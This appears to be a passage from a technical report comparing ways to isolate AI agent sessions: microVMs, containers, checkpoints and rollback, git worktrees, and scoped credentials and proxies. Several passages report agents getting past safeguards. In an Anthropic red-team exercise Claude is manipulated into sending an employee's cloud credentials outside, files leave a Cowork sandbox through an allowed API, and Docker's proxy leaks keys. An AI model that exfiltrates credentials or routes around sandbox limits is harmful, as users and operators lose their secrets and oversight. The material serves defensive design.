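Two sessions in separate virtual machines on one host still share the host's kernel, the hypervisor and the hardware, so operators put further restrictions around each virtual machine. *Lambda isolation technologies*, from Amazon Web Services, lists a filter on the system calls available in each environment, network rules between machines, a restricted view of the host's files, and limits on disk and network speed. The speed limits are meant to stop one guest from overloading the host's storage. Virtual machines can still affect the timing of each other's work through shared hardware, which matters more for deliberate signalling than for mistakes.

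The reference tables are no safer in a microVM than in a container if the company attaches them with permission to write.

### When a container's limits end before its resources do

Namespaces and control groups are separate mechanisms, and Li and colleagues studied what happens when one outlasts the other. Normally both disappear when a container ends, along with the resources it created. But two containers can share a namespace, for example to exchange data through shared memory. If one of them ends, its control group disappears, but the namespace remains because the other container still uses it. Any memory the ended container allocated in that namespace also remains, but no control group counts it anymore. If that container restarts, its memory count starts again at zero.

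The researchers built a detector for such cases. It starts two containers with a shared namespace. The first creates a resource, such as a block of shared memory, and then restarts, and the second tries to use that resource. After each step, the detector reads the resource count in both containers' control groups. If the count falls to zero after the restart and stays there while the second container can still use the resource, the limit has failed.

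Researchers tested four container tools, Docker, Podman, Pouch and Kubernetes. All four failed with shared memory and virtual network devices, and Docker, Podman and Pouch also failed with process numbers. In one trial, an attack container that restarted automatically used up a host's 8 GB of memory in about 23 seconds. An agent's program that crashes repeatedly and leaves shared memory behind each time could do the same by accident, though probably more slowly.

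Li and colleagues also measured how common shared namespaces are. Of the 824,353 GitHub repositories they found whose software can run in containers, 15.64% had instructions or settings that called for a shared namespace. They then examined 541 of these projects by hand, each with more than 200 stars. About 86% shared the network, usually to simplify its configuration, and about 10% shared the namespace for communication between processes, mostly for deep learning.

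An operator can place one overall limit on a group of containers that share a namespace. This doesn't work if a container shares a namespace with the host, because the limit would also apply to the host's services. The researchers instead changed the kernel to label each resource with the control group responsible for it. When a container ends, the kernel moves any resources the container left behind to a reserve with its own limit, and releases the oldest ones when the reserve fills up. If another container uses one of these resources, the kernel counts it toward that container's limit. In repeated tests, the containers stayed within their limits. Standard benchmarks slowed by less than 0.5% on average, and real applications took about 3.6% (42 milliseconds) longer to start on Kubernetes.

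These results are evidence against shared namespaces more than against containers in general, since two sessions whose containers share no namespace do not have this problem. A supporter of microVMs could reply that a container's isolation depends on several mechanisms working together, each with its own settings. A microVM gets its memory from outside, so anything a crashed program leaves behind still counts toward that machine's total.

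### One session from request to teardown

AgentCore Runtime, Amazon's hosting service for agents, gives each session a Firecracker microVM by default. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes what happens to that microVM over time.

Suppose B's user uploads a spreadsheet. The company's backend, the server between its users and AgentCore, sends the request with a session ID of at least 33 characters. No microVM exists for this ID yet, so AgentCore starts one with B's agent inside. Later requests with the same ID go to the same microVM, where the agent still has its files and whatever it held in memory. The backend can also use that ID to run shell commands in the agent's environment.

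The session counts as active while the agent works and as idle once it has finished. If the agent is running a long calculation in the background, its program must report this when AgentCore checks its status, or AgentCore will treat the session as idle. By default, AgentCore stops the microVM after 15 minutes without activity, and after eight hours even if the session is still active. It also stops the microVM if the backend requests it or a health check fails. AgentCore then destroys the microVM and clears its memory.

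AWS uses "session" in a slightly wider sense than this report, because the ID remains valid after the machine is gone. If B's user comes back after lunch, the same ID leads to a new microVM with none of B's variables and, unless the company has set up persistent storage, none of its files. The agent's conversation record may still mention a table that no longer exists. Trying to use that table should at least produce an error, which the agent can correct by loading the spreadsheet again.

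According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the system records file permissions on persistent storage but does not enforce them, because the agent is the machine's only user. An agent that marks its input file as read-only can therefore still overwrite it by accident during the same session.

Starting every machine from scratch takes time, so AWS also offers a version of AgentCore that starts from a snapshot. As AWS's *microVMs* explains, the service prepares the environment once, saves its state, and restores a copy for each new machine. Each change to the company's agent requires a new preparation, which takes several minutes. The agent's program must report that it is ready within 120 seconds of starting, or the preparation fails.

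Sessions started from the same snapshot can interfere with each other even when each has its own machine. Lambda MicroVMs, an Amazon service that lets customers start and stop microVMs directly, also starts machines from snapshots, and AWS warns that any value meant to be unique will be the same in every machine if it was saved in the snapshot. Suppose an agent's program picks a random folder name in the company's online storage at start-up. If it does so before the snapshot is taken, A and B both get that name and overwrite each other's results. AWS advises developers to generate such values after each machine has started.

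### How a wrong session ID defeats the virtual machine

AgentCore checks whether a caller may use an agent, but not whether the caller may use a particular session. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that the service checks the format of a session ID but does not verify whose it is. In many products, one backend sends all users' requests with one set of Amazon credentials, so AgentCore treats all of those users as the same caller.

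Suppose the company's backend keeps the current session ID in a global variable. B's request arrives, and the backend puts B's ID in the variable. Before it forwards the request, A's user sends one too, and A's ID replaces B's. The backend then forwards B's spreadsheet under A's ID, and AgentCore delivers it to A's microVM. A's customer file is in the working folder there, so B's code may read A's data. If the agent keeps a persistent Python process, the German number format is also still set, and B's total is wrong again.

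The microVM works as designed and contains whatever runs under one ID, but the backend has put two sessions under the same ID, so they share a microVM. The ChatGPT outage of March 2023 had a similar cause, with users' data crossing in a connection rather than where the work was done. A global variable in the backend is the same kind of mistake that the microVM was supposed to make harmless in the agent's code.

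AWS says customers are responsible for mapping users to sessions. It tells developers to keep the mapping on their server, derive the ID from the logged-in user, and never accept an ID directly from the user's browser or app. For products with high security needs, AWS recommends separate credentials for each user or group of users, and says its permission system will then keep their sessions apart. Because those permissions apply to agents and not to sessions, each user or group also seems to need a separately deployed agent.

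Amazon's logs record the caller and the session ID for each request, so they can show when a caller has entered someone else's session. If everyone's requests carry the same credentials, the log shows the same caller for all of them. The company would then need its own record of which user sent which request.

Microsoft's equivalent service, dynamic sessions in Azure Container Apps, leaves the same task to the customer. Microsoft explains that one valid access token opens any session in the customer's pool, so only the application should hold the token. It also recommends session identifiers that nobody can guess. These protect against a user who tries other people's identifiers, but not against a backend that sends the wrong one.

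The choice of identifier also determines how much a session includes. Microsoft suggests using the user ID for a web application and the conversation ID for a chatbot. With the user ID, all of a user's conversations run in one environment and share its files. The virtual machine then separates users from each other, but separating one user's tasks still requires another boundary.

Anthropic's experience suggests that code like the backend's deserves the closest review. Anthropic writes that the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filter in its products have been dependable, and that its most consequential failure was in a network proxy it wrote itself.

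### What cloud services promise between one customer's sessions

A cloud provider always separates one paying customer from another, but the company in the spreadsheet example is a single customer, and both A and B belong to it. The table compares what several services put between two such sessions.

| Service | Boundary | Time limit | What sessions or agents of one customer can share |
|---|---|---|---|
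| AgentCore, microVM type | One Firecracker microVM per session ID | 15 minutes idle, 8 hours in total, by default | Everything in the microVM, if they use the same ID |
| AgentCore, Instances type | One server from Amazon's EC2 service per session | 14 days | Files and graphics processors, for agents in one session |
| Lambda MicroVMs | One Firecracker microVM per user, session or job, as the customer decides | 8 hours | Values in a common snapshot, and everything in a microVM that the customer uses for both |
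| Azure dynamic sessions | One Hyper-V sandbox per identifier | Ends after an idle period | Everything in the sandbox, if they use the same identifier |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Operator's choice, such as gVisor or Kata Containers | Operator can set an end time | Depends on that choice |
| Code execution in claude.ai | gVisor container with files for one session only | End of the session | The host's kernel, beneath gVisor |
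| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's own computer | None given | Folders that the user attaches |

Session isolation means different things for AgentCore's two types. A microVM session has one agent, while the newer Instances type lets a customer put several agents in one session to work on the same files. According to InfoQ (2026), these agents can call each other as tools until they finish the job. AWS states that agents on one instance are not isolated from each other, whether they run in containers or as plain processes, and must trust each other. In this report's terms, an Instances session that holds two agents with separate tasks is a shared runtime, and A's cleanup could again delete B's files.

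An instance also lasts much longer than a microVM. According to AWS's *Instances*, AgentCore ends the server after at most 14 days but keeps its storage volumes and attaches them to a new server when the customer uses the session again. A file that A damages on the first day will still be damaged on the new server. Customers accept this in return for long jobs and graphics processors, which the microVM type doesn't support.

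AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs for companies that have to run code their own developers did not write. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* promises "no shared kernel and no shared resources between users". Each microVM does have its own kernel, but "no shared resources" can't be literally true of two microVMs on one host, since they share its hardware. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026), by a developer who writes about Amazon's services, says that AgentCore and Lambda MicroVMs use the same Firecracker boundary but differ in what the customer may do inside it. AgentCore manages a container in the microVM, while Lambda MicroVMs give the customer the whole microVM.

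Firecracker by itself doesn't guarantee a fresh environment for each session. Ordinary AWS Lambda functions run in Firecracker microVMs, but AWS may reuse an environment for later calls to the same function, so two agent sessions could run in it one after the other.

Azure Container Apps runs each code interpreter session in its own sandbox, isolated by Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* lists running code from language models as one of the intended uses. There are no further boundaries inside a session, so anyone who uses it can read its files and environment variables. The service destroys a session after a set period without requests.

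Kubernetes, the open-source system for running containers across many machines, introduced Agent Sandbox because an agent typically needs one long-lived container with its own state, which its existing tools handled badly (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project as an orchestrator, which creates and manages sandboxes but leaves the isolation to gVisor, Kata Containers or a similar program. Two companies that both run Agent Sandbox can therefore have stronger or weaker isolation between their sessions, depending on the program they use.

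Anthropic uses two designs for different products. In claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. This design is meant to protect Anthropic's servers from the code and users from each other, but it leaves Claude without a lasting workspace or access to the user's own files.

Claude Cowork does office work on the user's own computer, so it needs access to some of the user's files. It runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and the user chooses which folder to attach. Anthropic did not want to rely on permission requests, because someone without programming experience can't judge a complicated shell command. The virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still damage anything in the attached folder, and two tasks that use the same folder can damage each other's work. Cowork can attach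 a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. This stops one task from deleting another's files, but not necessarily from overwriting them.

### Start-up time, memory and price

AWS says virtual machines traditionally take minutes to start and containers take seconds, but it describes the start of a Lambda MicroVM as "near-instant". Other providers' figures are for assigning a session to a sandbox that is already running. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) reports a wait of less than one second for Agent Sandbox. Microsoft says Azure assigns a session in milliseconds. *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, a secondary guide, reports 300 assignments per second in one cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds.

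Such delays are short compared with the model's response time. But the figures come from the providers, directly or secondhand, and they measure how fast a pool hands over a prepared machine. If more sessions arrive than the pool has machines, the later ones wait for a full start. Keeping machines ready also costs money.

Each microVM uses extra memory for as long as it runs, because it holds its own kernel and its own copy of the agent's libraries and data. Ten sessions that analyse the same large table therefore hold ten copies of it instead of sharing one, as they could in a single Python process.

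The number of sessions that fit on a server also depends on how the operator plans for peaks in memory use. Suppose each session uses 1 GB on average but sometimes needs 4 GB. Ignoring the host's own needs, a 64 GB server has room for 16 sessions if the operator reserves 4 GB for each, or 64 if the operator reserves only the average. With 64 sessions, the server could run out of memory if several peaked together, so one session's memory use could affect the others even though they run in separate virtual machines. Lambda MicroVMs let the customer choose a baseline for each machine, and AWS says a machine can grow to four times that baseline when it is busy.

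InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* quotes a Reddit user who calculated that a microVM with one processor and 2 GB of memory costs $3.03 a day. At that rate, an hour costs about 13 cents and the eight-hour maximum about $1. Amazon charges less while a machine is suspended, so the total depends mostly on how long the agents are active.

The same user found this more than nine times as expensive as the spot price of Fargate, Amazon's service for running containers. The comparison shows little about what isolation itself costs, because Fargate also runs its containers in microVMs, as *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* points out, and spot prices are discounted for capacity that Amazon may take back at short notice. InfoQ nonetheless presents the difference as the price of a virtual machine's isolation and of the ability to suspend and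 resume.

The microVM type of AgentCore also limits images to 2 GB, which is too small for some code repositories, according to AWS's documentation for a sample coding-agent project. The Instances type avoids this limit but adds a management fee to the price of the server. Customers also keep paying for storage while a session is stopped, according to Classmethod, a Japanese technology company that tried it.

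### Reliability and monitoring

A virtual machine adds a point of failure. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine didn't start, the user had no working product and no agent to help find the fault. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop to the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so the agent can now report the problem and help fix it. Anthropic considers the loss of security small because the code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

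The boundary also hides activity inside the session from security software outside it. Many companies run such software on employees' computers to monitor which programs start and which files they open. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that this software could detect only the hypervisor process, not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

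Running an agent in a virtual machine can make accidents, as well as attacks, harder to trace. If an agent deletes files in an attached folder, the security software may see the hypervisor's process remove them but not which command or task was responsible. On Azure, how much a company can see depends on the type of session. Microsoft writes the output of custom containers to its log service, but a code interpreter session returns its output only to the application that called it. If the application doesn't save that output, the company may have no record of it once the session is gone.

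## The case for shared workspaces with checkpoints and undo

The virtual machine in Claude Cowork can't protect the folder the user attaches, because the agent's job is to change the files in it. Supporters of the third view argue that agents are useful because they change files that other people and agents also use, and that a boundary that kept every change inside the session would keep the results inside too. They would let sessions change the workspace but treat each change as provisional. The system would save the earlier state, and a person or a program would decide later whether to keep the change.

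Checkpoints and undo also offer a way around constant permission requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that people routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS instead holds the agent's changes for review and keeps snapshots for correcting mistakes.

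The *Checkpoints* documentation for Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, claims that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". How close it gets depends on what the checkpoint contains and what other sessions have done since it was taken.

### A hidden git repository

Git, the version-tracking program most software developers use, stores a project's history as a series of commits, each recording the state of the files at one moment. Cline keeps a git repository separate from the project's own and commits to it after every tool use, whether the tool edited a file or ran a command. Each commit is a checkpoint that the user can restore.

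The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the files, the model still has the record of what went wrong and can try a different solution. Restoring only the conversation removes the messages sent after the checkpoint and leaves the files as they are.

Gemini CLI has a similar design but saves at a different moment. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it creates a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that changes files, before the tool runs. The checkpoint also includes the conversation and the pending tool call.

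Both tools save only the project's files, so restoring a checkpoint does not remove a package that a command installed elsewhere on the machine or stop a server that it started.

A hidden repository also records what changed but not which session changed it. Suppose sessions A and B work in the same folder, and A's user restores a checkpoint from ten o'clock. All the project's files return to their ten o'clock state, so A's undo destroys B's later edits, which is itself a session leak.

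Checkpoints take up disk space, and Cline warns that they can slow the agent down in very large repositories. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that its Hermes agent now has them off by default because the stored data grows and "most users never use /rollback". Perhaps those users rarely needed to undo anything, or they relied on their project's own git history. But a user who hasn't turned checkpoints on before a mistake can't use them to reverse it.

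### Saving only what changes

Copying a whole project before every step is slow if the project is large. Copy-on-write avoids this by leaving the original files alone and copying data only when someone changes it. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox that does this with a stack of file layers:

1. The original files are in a read-only layer, with an empty writable layer on top. When the agent reads a file, the system takes it from the highest layer that contains it.
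2. When the agent changes a file, the change goes into the writable layer, and the original stays as it was.
3. To save a checkpoint, the system makes the current writable layer read-only and adds a new, empty one above it.
4. To roll back, the system returns to the stack it recorded for that checkpoint and again puts an empty writable layer on top.

Checkpoints and rollbacks don't copy any files. In the analysed runs, a step changed on average about 0.005% of the stored file data, so a full copy would mostly have duplicated unchanged data.

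Undo has to restore the memory of the agent's running processes along with its files. If the system restored only the files, a Python process might still hold a table computed from a file that no longer exists. If it restored only the memory, the process would continue with files that had changed since the checkpoint.

DeltaBox therefore saves both between two actions. It duplicates the agent's process with `fork`, an operating-system function that copies memory only when one of the two processes changes it. The duplicate stays frozen, and rolling back starts a new working process from it. DeltaBox also writes the process to disk in the background, as a slower fallback.

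Dong and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of an agent that fixes bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent explores several solutions and often returns to earlier steps. Runs averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 rollbacks. The table gives the average time per checkpoint and per rollback in milliseconds.

| System | Checkpoint | Rollback |
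|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| E2B, a microVM service the researchers ran on their own server | 1,072 | 425 |
| CubeSandbox, another virtual machine sandbox | 840 | 644 |
| Process dumps with file snapshots | 568 | 610 |
| Copying the project once and rerunning the agent's commands | 313 | 14,221 |

DeltaBox takes each checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's response, so the checkpoint doesn't delay the agent. In replays of 12 full runs, checkpoints and rollbacks on DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time that the model and the agent's actions took. On E2B they added 64% to 86%, and on CubeSandbox 74% to 104%.

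The researchers who built DeltaBox also chose the workload and ran the competing systems. The workload favours fast rollback. A one-second delay hardly matters if an agent saves its state every few minutes and its user restores it twice a week. The researchers ran 61 checks of the file system's behaviour, all of which passed, but they did not measure how often a rollback repairs a real mistake by an agent.

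The frozen processes take up memory, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can save memory by skipping full checkpoints after commands that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in one experiment, but it has to rerun those commands after a rollback.

DeltaBox can keep several attempts at a task inside one virtual machine. Each attempt has its own process and writable layer, so rolling one back doesn't affect the others. But the attempts share the machine's kernel and any files outside the task's repository, and DeltaBox saves neither. A file that one attempt leaves in the temporary folder could therefore interfere with another, even after a rollback.

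### Transactions around single commands

Databases group operations into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies this idea to an agent's commands. Yan's prototype runs read-only commands directly and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command ends with an error code, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

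In Yan's notation, $S_t$ is the state before command $C$, and $\Delta_C$ is what the command changes:

$$S_{t+1} = \begin{cases} S_t + \Delta_C & \text{if } C \text{ succeeds} \\ S_t & \text{if } C \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

Yan tested the prototype on ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. It rolled back all 20 failed changes and blocked all 20 destructive commands. Both samples are small and come from Yan's own test set. Even if the 20 attempts in each sample were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

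Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these two times imply about 39%. Most of the added time came from copying the 250 MB project folder, so a larger folder would take longer.

The prototype decides whether to roll back based only on the error code. In the spreadsheet example, A's change of number format produces no error, so the prototype would commit it. Deleting the wrong folder normally produces no error either, so the prototype would commit that too unless the deletion is on the list of blocked commands. It can also roll back too much. A test program usually ends with an error code when it finds a bug, so the prototype would undo any report the program had just saved in the project folder.

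Yan's formula describes a single agent. If agent B saves a file in the same folder while agent A's command is running, and the command fails, restoring $S_t$ deletes B's file. To prevent this, the system has to make B wait or give B its own copy of the files.

### Git worktrees for parallel agents

Git can provide that copy as a worktree, an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. A worktree usually has its own branch, which is a separate line of commits. Anthropic suggests running each Claude Code session in its own worktree, so that one session can build a feature while another fixes a bug.

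The Git manual (2025) says a new worktree shares everything with the repository "except per-worktree files such as HEAD, index, etc." `HEAD` records which commit or branch the folder is on, and the index lists the changes prepared for the next commit. The working files are also separate, so A can edit a file without changing B's copy.

The worktrees share the repository's history and most of the names that point into it, such as branches and tags. By default, they also share its configuration file. If A moves a tag or changes a shared setting, B's next git command can give a different result. Developers can turn on an extension that gives each worktree its own settings.

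Git prevents some collisions by default. It won't check out a branch in a new worktree if another worktree already has that branch, and it won't remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes. The `--force` option overrides both rules. But Git doesn't restrict which folders a program can access, so if the worktrees are next to each other and A's cleanup runs one folder too high, it can delete B's worktree as well.

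Git doesn't manage ports, databases or caches, so two worktrees on one machine share them unless someone separates them. Microsoft (2026) published an account by a developer who started the same application from several worktrees, and the running copies conflicted over ports. The developer fixed this by automatically assigning different ports to each worktree.

A port conflict usually produces an error, but a conflict over a shared database may not. OpenReplay warns that if an agent changes a database's structure from one worktree, the change affects every other worktree that uses it. Worktrees on the same machine also share package caches. *Multi-Agent / Multi-Worktree Setup*, a guide for developers of the educational platform Kolibri, tells them to give each agent its own data folder, because agents otherwise share the default folder, which causes database locking conflicts.

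These resources can be separated on a single database server. *Your Setup Script Should Support Git Worktrees*, a developer's blog post, describes running one set of services for all worktrees and giving each worktree its own ports, database names and section of the cache. This uses less memory than a full set of services for every worktree, but it depends on the setup script covering everything the application uses.

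### When a rollback protects B and when it doesn't

Suppose the company keeps its purchasing program in a git repository, and A and B start from the same commit in separate worktrees. A has to make the program read German spreadsheets, and B has to write a monthly report. A's first attempt removes every full stop from the numbers, so a price of 12.50 becomes 1250. A's tests fail, and A restores its last checkpoint. This doesn't affect B's work, because the faulty edit was only in A's files.

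Now suppose A and B work in one folder. B runs its report after A's edit and saves a total that is far too high. A then undoes the edit, which corrects the program but leaves B's saved total wrong. Anyone who checks the program afterwards will find no fault that explains the total.

Database engineers call this a dirty read. One remedy is to keep B from reading A's changes until A commits. Separate worktrees or file layers do this for files. Another is to record what B has read and roll B back along with A. B then loses its work, and any session that has used B's results has to be rolled back too.

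Separate files don't prevent every dirty read. Anthropic lets Claude Code sessions in different worktrees send each other their findings. If session A tells session B that the average price has risen a hundredfold and then rolls back the edit behind that figure, B still has a message, sent through a permitted channel, with a result that A never committed.

Changes can be incompatible even after both sessions have committed them. Suppose A changes the price function to return cents instead of euros, to avoid rounding errors, but B's new report uses the same function and expects euros.

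```python
# prices.py when A and B start
def unit_price(row):
    return float(row["price"])                 # euros

# prices.py after A's edit
def unit_price(row):
    return round(float(row["price"]) * 100)    # cents

# report.py, a new file in B's worktree
total = sum(unit_price(row) for row in rows)
print(f"Total: {total:.2f} euros")
```

A updates all the code that calls the function except B's report, which exists only in B's worktree. Git merges the branches by comparing each with their common starting point. It accepts a change to a passage that only one branch has changed, and normally reports a conflict if both have changed the same passage in different ways. Here A changed existing files and B added a new one, so git merges the branches without a conflict, and the report's total becomes a hundred times too high.

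Augment Code, a company that sells tools for parallel agents, writes that with worktrees, conflicts "move to merge time, where standard git tooling detects them". Git detects conflicts in the text, but not a change in what a function's result means. The tests in each worktree may also have passed, because neither worktree contained the other's change. Rerunning both sets of tests on the merged code would catch the error if B had written a test that checks the report against a known total.

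Under the non-interference definition, this error isn't a session leak, because the merge is a permitted channel. A stronger boundary between A and B wouldn't have prevented it, since each session did its own task correctly and the error arose when the company combined the results.

### Unnoticed errors and actions that can't be undone

Undo only helps if someone notices the mistake. Cline suggests that users let the agent work without approvals, review the final result, and restore a checkpoint if something is wrong. People may review one final result more carefully than dozens of permission requests. But an error such as a wrong total is no easier to recognise at the end than it was earlier.

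The later someone finds the error, the more work depends on it. Restoring a three-week-old checkpoint would discard everything the other sessions have done in that folder since then. Git can reverse A's commit alone and keep the later ones, provided they don't conflict with the reversal. Any figures that other sessions calculated from the wrong total remain wrong until someone finds and recalculates them. Supporters of checkpoints can fairly reply that a virtual machine wouldn't have caught the error either, and that with a checkpoint the company at least has the earlier version.

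The other main objection is that some actions take effect outside the workspace. Yan notes that restoring files can't unsend a web request. DeltaBox keeps network connections working through a rollback, but it doesn't undo anything the remote system has already done.

A rollback can cause a second mistake. In DeltaBox, the restored agent process continues from the checkpoint with no record of the rollback. If A ordered ten laptops after the checkpoint, the process has no record of the order and may place it again. Dong and colleagues consider it harmless to repeat requests that have the same effect however often the agent sends them, such as downloading a package. For other requests, such as database writes, they suggest transactions at the outside service, delayed outputs or compensating actions.

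Delaying outputs is the most direct reply to the objection. When A sends an email, the system puts it in a queue. If A's work passes review, the system commits the work and sends the email. If not, it discards both. Delay suits messages and notifications because the agent rarely needs an immediate answer to them.

Delaying an external action is harder if the agent needs a response to continue. Suppose agent A has to book a meeting room and include the confirmation number in an invitation. If the system delays the booking, A can't finish the invitation. The system could instead commit A's work just before the booking, make the booking, and start a new transaction. A later rollback could then safely go back only as far as the booking, unless the system also cancelled the room.

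Cancelling the room would be a compensating action, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. In Yan's example, an agent starts a cloud server and then fails a later check, so the system has the cloud provider shut the server down. For this to work in general, the system needs a way to reverse every action it allows, but some actions can't be fully reversed. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on the original. B may also have read a wrong database entry before the system corrected it.

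Delays and compensating actions both depend on the system detecting what the agent has done outside the workspace. If A's code has the password to the company's mail server, it can connect to the server and send the email without going through the queue.

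## The case for limiting credentials and shared services

Supporters of the fourth view would not give A the password to the mail server. They point out that a session can run in a perfect virtual machine and still damage others through a database, storage bucket or package server that it is allowed to use. They therefore argue that the boundary has to depend on what a session has permission to reach and change.

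Agents often start with far more permissions than they need. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, writes that Amazon's agent Kiro inherits all the permissions of the engineer who runs it and has no separate identity with narrower permissions. If the engineer starts ten sessions, all ten can change anything the engineer can change, and the services they use can't distinguish one session from another.

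### Credentials for a single session

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. A program outside the sandbox can issue each session a credential that names the session, covers only certain actions and expires soon, instead of giving every session the company's own key.

In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's own credentials in the password store of the user's computer and gives the virtual machine a token for one session with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without logging the user out. *Security & limits*, 21st.dev's documentation for its agent platform, describes a similar token that names the user, the team and the sandbox and expires before the sandbox can. That token only gives access to a proxy, so anyone who copied it could not use it to log in to the company's database.

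Expiry also helps with programs that outlive their session. If A leaves behind a script that rewrites a table every ten minutes, the script loses access when the token expires, even if nobody finds it. But the token has to last long enough for the work. A one-hour token would interrupt a four-hour calculation unless something outside the sandbox renewed it.

A running session can also keep a permission longer than it needs to. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a system named PORTICO that issues a token for each part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is done. A session could then write to the price table while it updates prices, but not while it cleans up an hour later.

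Separate credentials also make mistakes easier to trace, because the database's log then shows which session deleted a table.

### A proxy that holds the secrets

A session does not have to hold the real credential at all. A proxy outside the sandbox can add it to each request on the way out. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Lens' *Credential Bindings*, documentation for another agent platform, describe much the same procedure:

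1. A's code sends a request to an outside service, with a placeholder where the key would normally go.
2. The proxy compares the destination with its rules, which determine whether the request may go out and which credential belongs to it.
3. The proxy ends the encrypted connection itself, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts, so that it can read and change the request.
4. It writes the real key into the request and forwards it to the service.

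The agent never sees the key, so it can't log it or save it to a file. Such accidents seem to be common. The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, according to @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選”* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Docker article. Commits made with AI help leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of commits by people alone.

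Withholding credentials from an agent protects them better than telling the agent not to misuse them. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful task that looked like routine work. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented this, since the instruction came from the user.

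Hiding a key does not reduce what the session can do with it. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* shows how a sandbox can use the developer's GitHub login. A program on the host fetches the token, keeps it for 55 minutes by default and then fetches it again. The agent never sees the token, but it can use GitHub as the developer would, including to delete any repository the developer can delete.

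The same applies to the keys developers use to log in to other machines. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, which summarises another Docker article, explains that code in a sandbox can't copy such a key but can have the host log in on its behalf. A network rule then has to limit which machines the code can log in to.

### When the proxy makes a mistake

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs. Developers install packages called kits, which set up an agent and its connections. The developer supplies a key and separately approves its use, and Docker records which domains a kit may use the key for. But until the end of November 2026, the proxy did not always enforce this restriction.

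Peyton Kennedy, of the security company Endor Labs, discovered the flaw. According to the Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, from IT之家, the proxy checked whether the developer had approved the service, such as GitHub, but not whether the request was going to an approved address. If a kit changed after approval, a real key could go to the wrong server without the developer being asked again. The log recorded an ordinary permitted connection and did not show that the proxy had added a key.

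The faulty code covered 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. The proxy now checks the destination against the addresses approved for that type of credential, and treats the approval as missing if there are no such addresses. PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread misuse, but that a leaked key could lead to unexpected charges and used-up quotas. That would also disrupt every other session that depends on the same key, even though nothing had broken out of a microVM.

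Docker had already corrected two other faults in this area. Both date from October 2026 and appear in *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities. One could cause a request to go to the wrong account because the proxy let through a credential supplied by the sandbox along with the proxy's own. The other could return login tokens to the sandbox unmasked.

These cases weaken the argument for a proxy but do not refute it, because without a proxy the keys would have been in the sandbox from the start. However, a proxy holds the keys of many sessions, so a single fault in it can affect all of them.

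### What an allowed address permits

Operators often use an allowlist to limit which network addresses a sandbox may contact. Anthropic thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations until files left a Claude Cowork sandbox through an address that the list correctly allowed.

The address was Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs. The API also accepts file uploads to any account whose key comes with the request, so allowing the address also allowed uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the entry permits every function that a session can reach at that address.

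Anthropic fixed this by checking the credential as well as the destination. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to the interface and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token. It also blocks options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

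The argument applies to accidents too. Suppose the company allowlists the address of its storage service so that sessions can download report templates, and the service also accepts deletions at that address. If A's code confuses two folder names during cleanup, the allowlist won't stop it from deleting the templates.

Anthropic's fix would not prevent this deletion, because A would be using its own valid token. The company could give A a token that only permits downloads. It could also allow only certain kinds of request, since the rules in Docker Sandboxes can match a web address's path and parameters as well as its domain. ceLLMate, a system for browser agents, also checks web requests, on the reasoning that any change an agent makes on a website must eventually reach the site's servers as a request.

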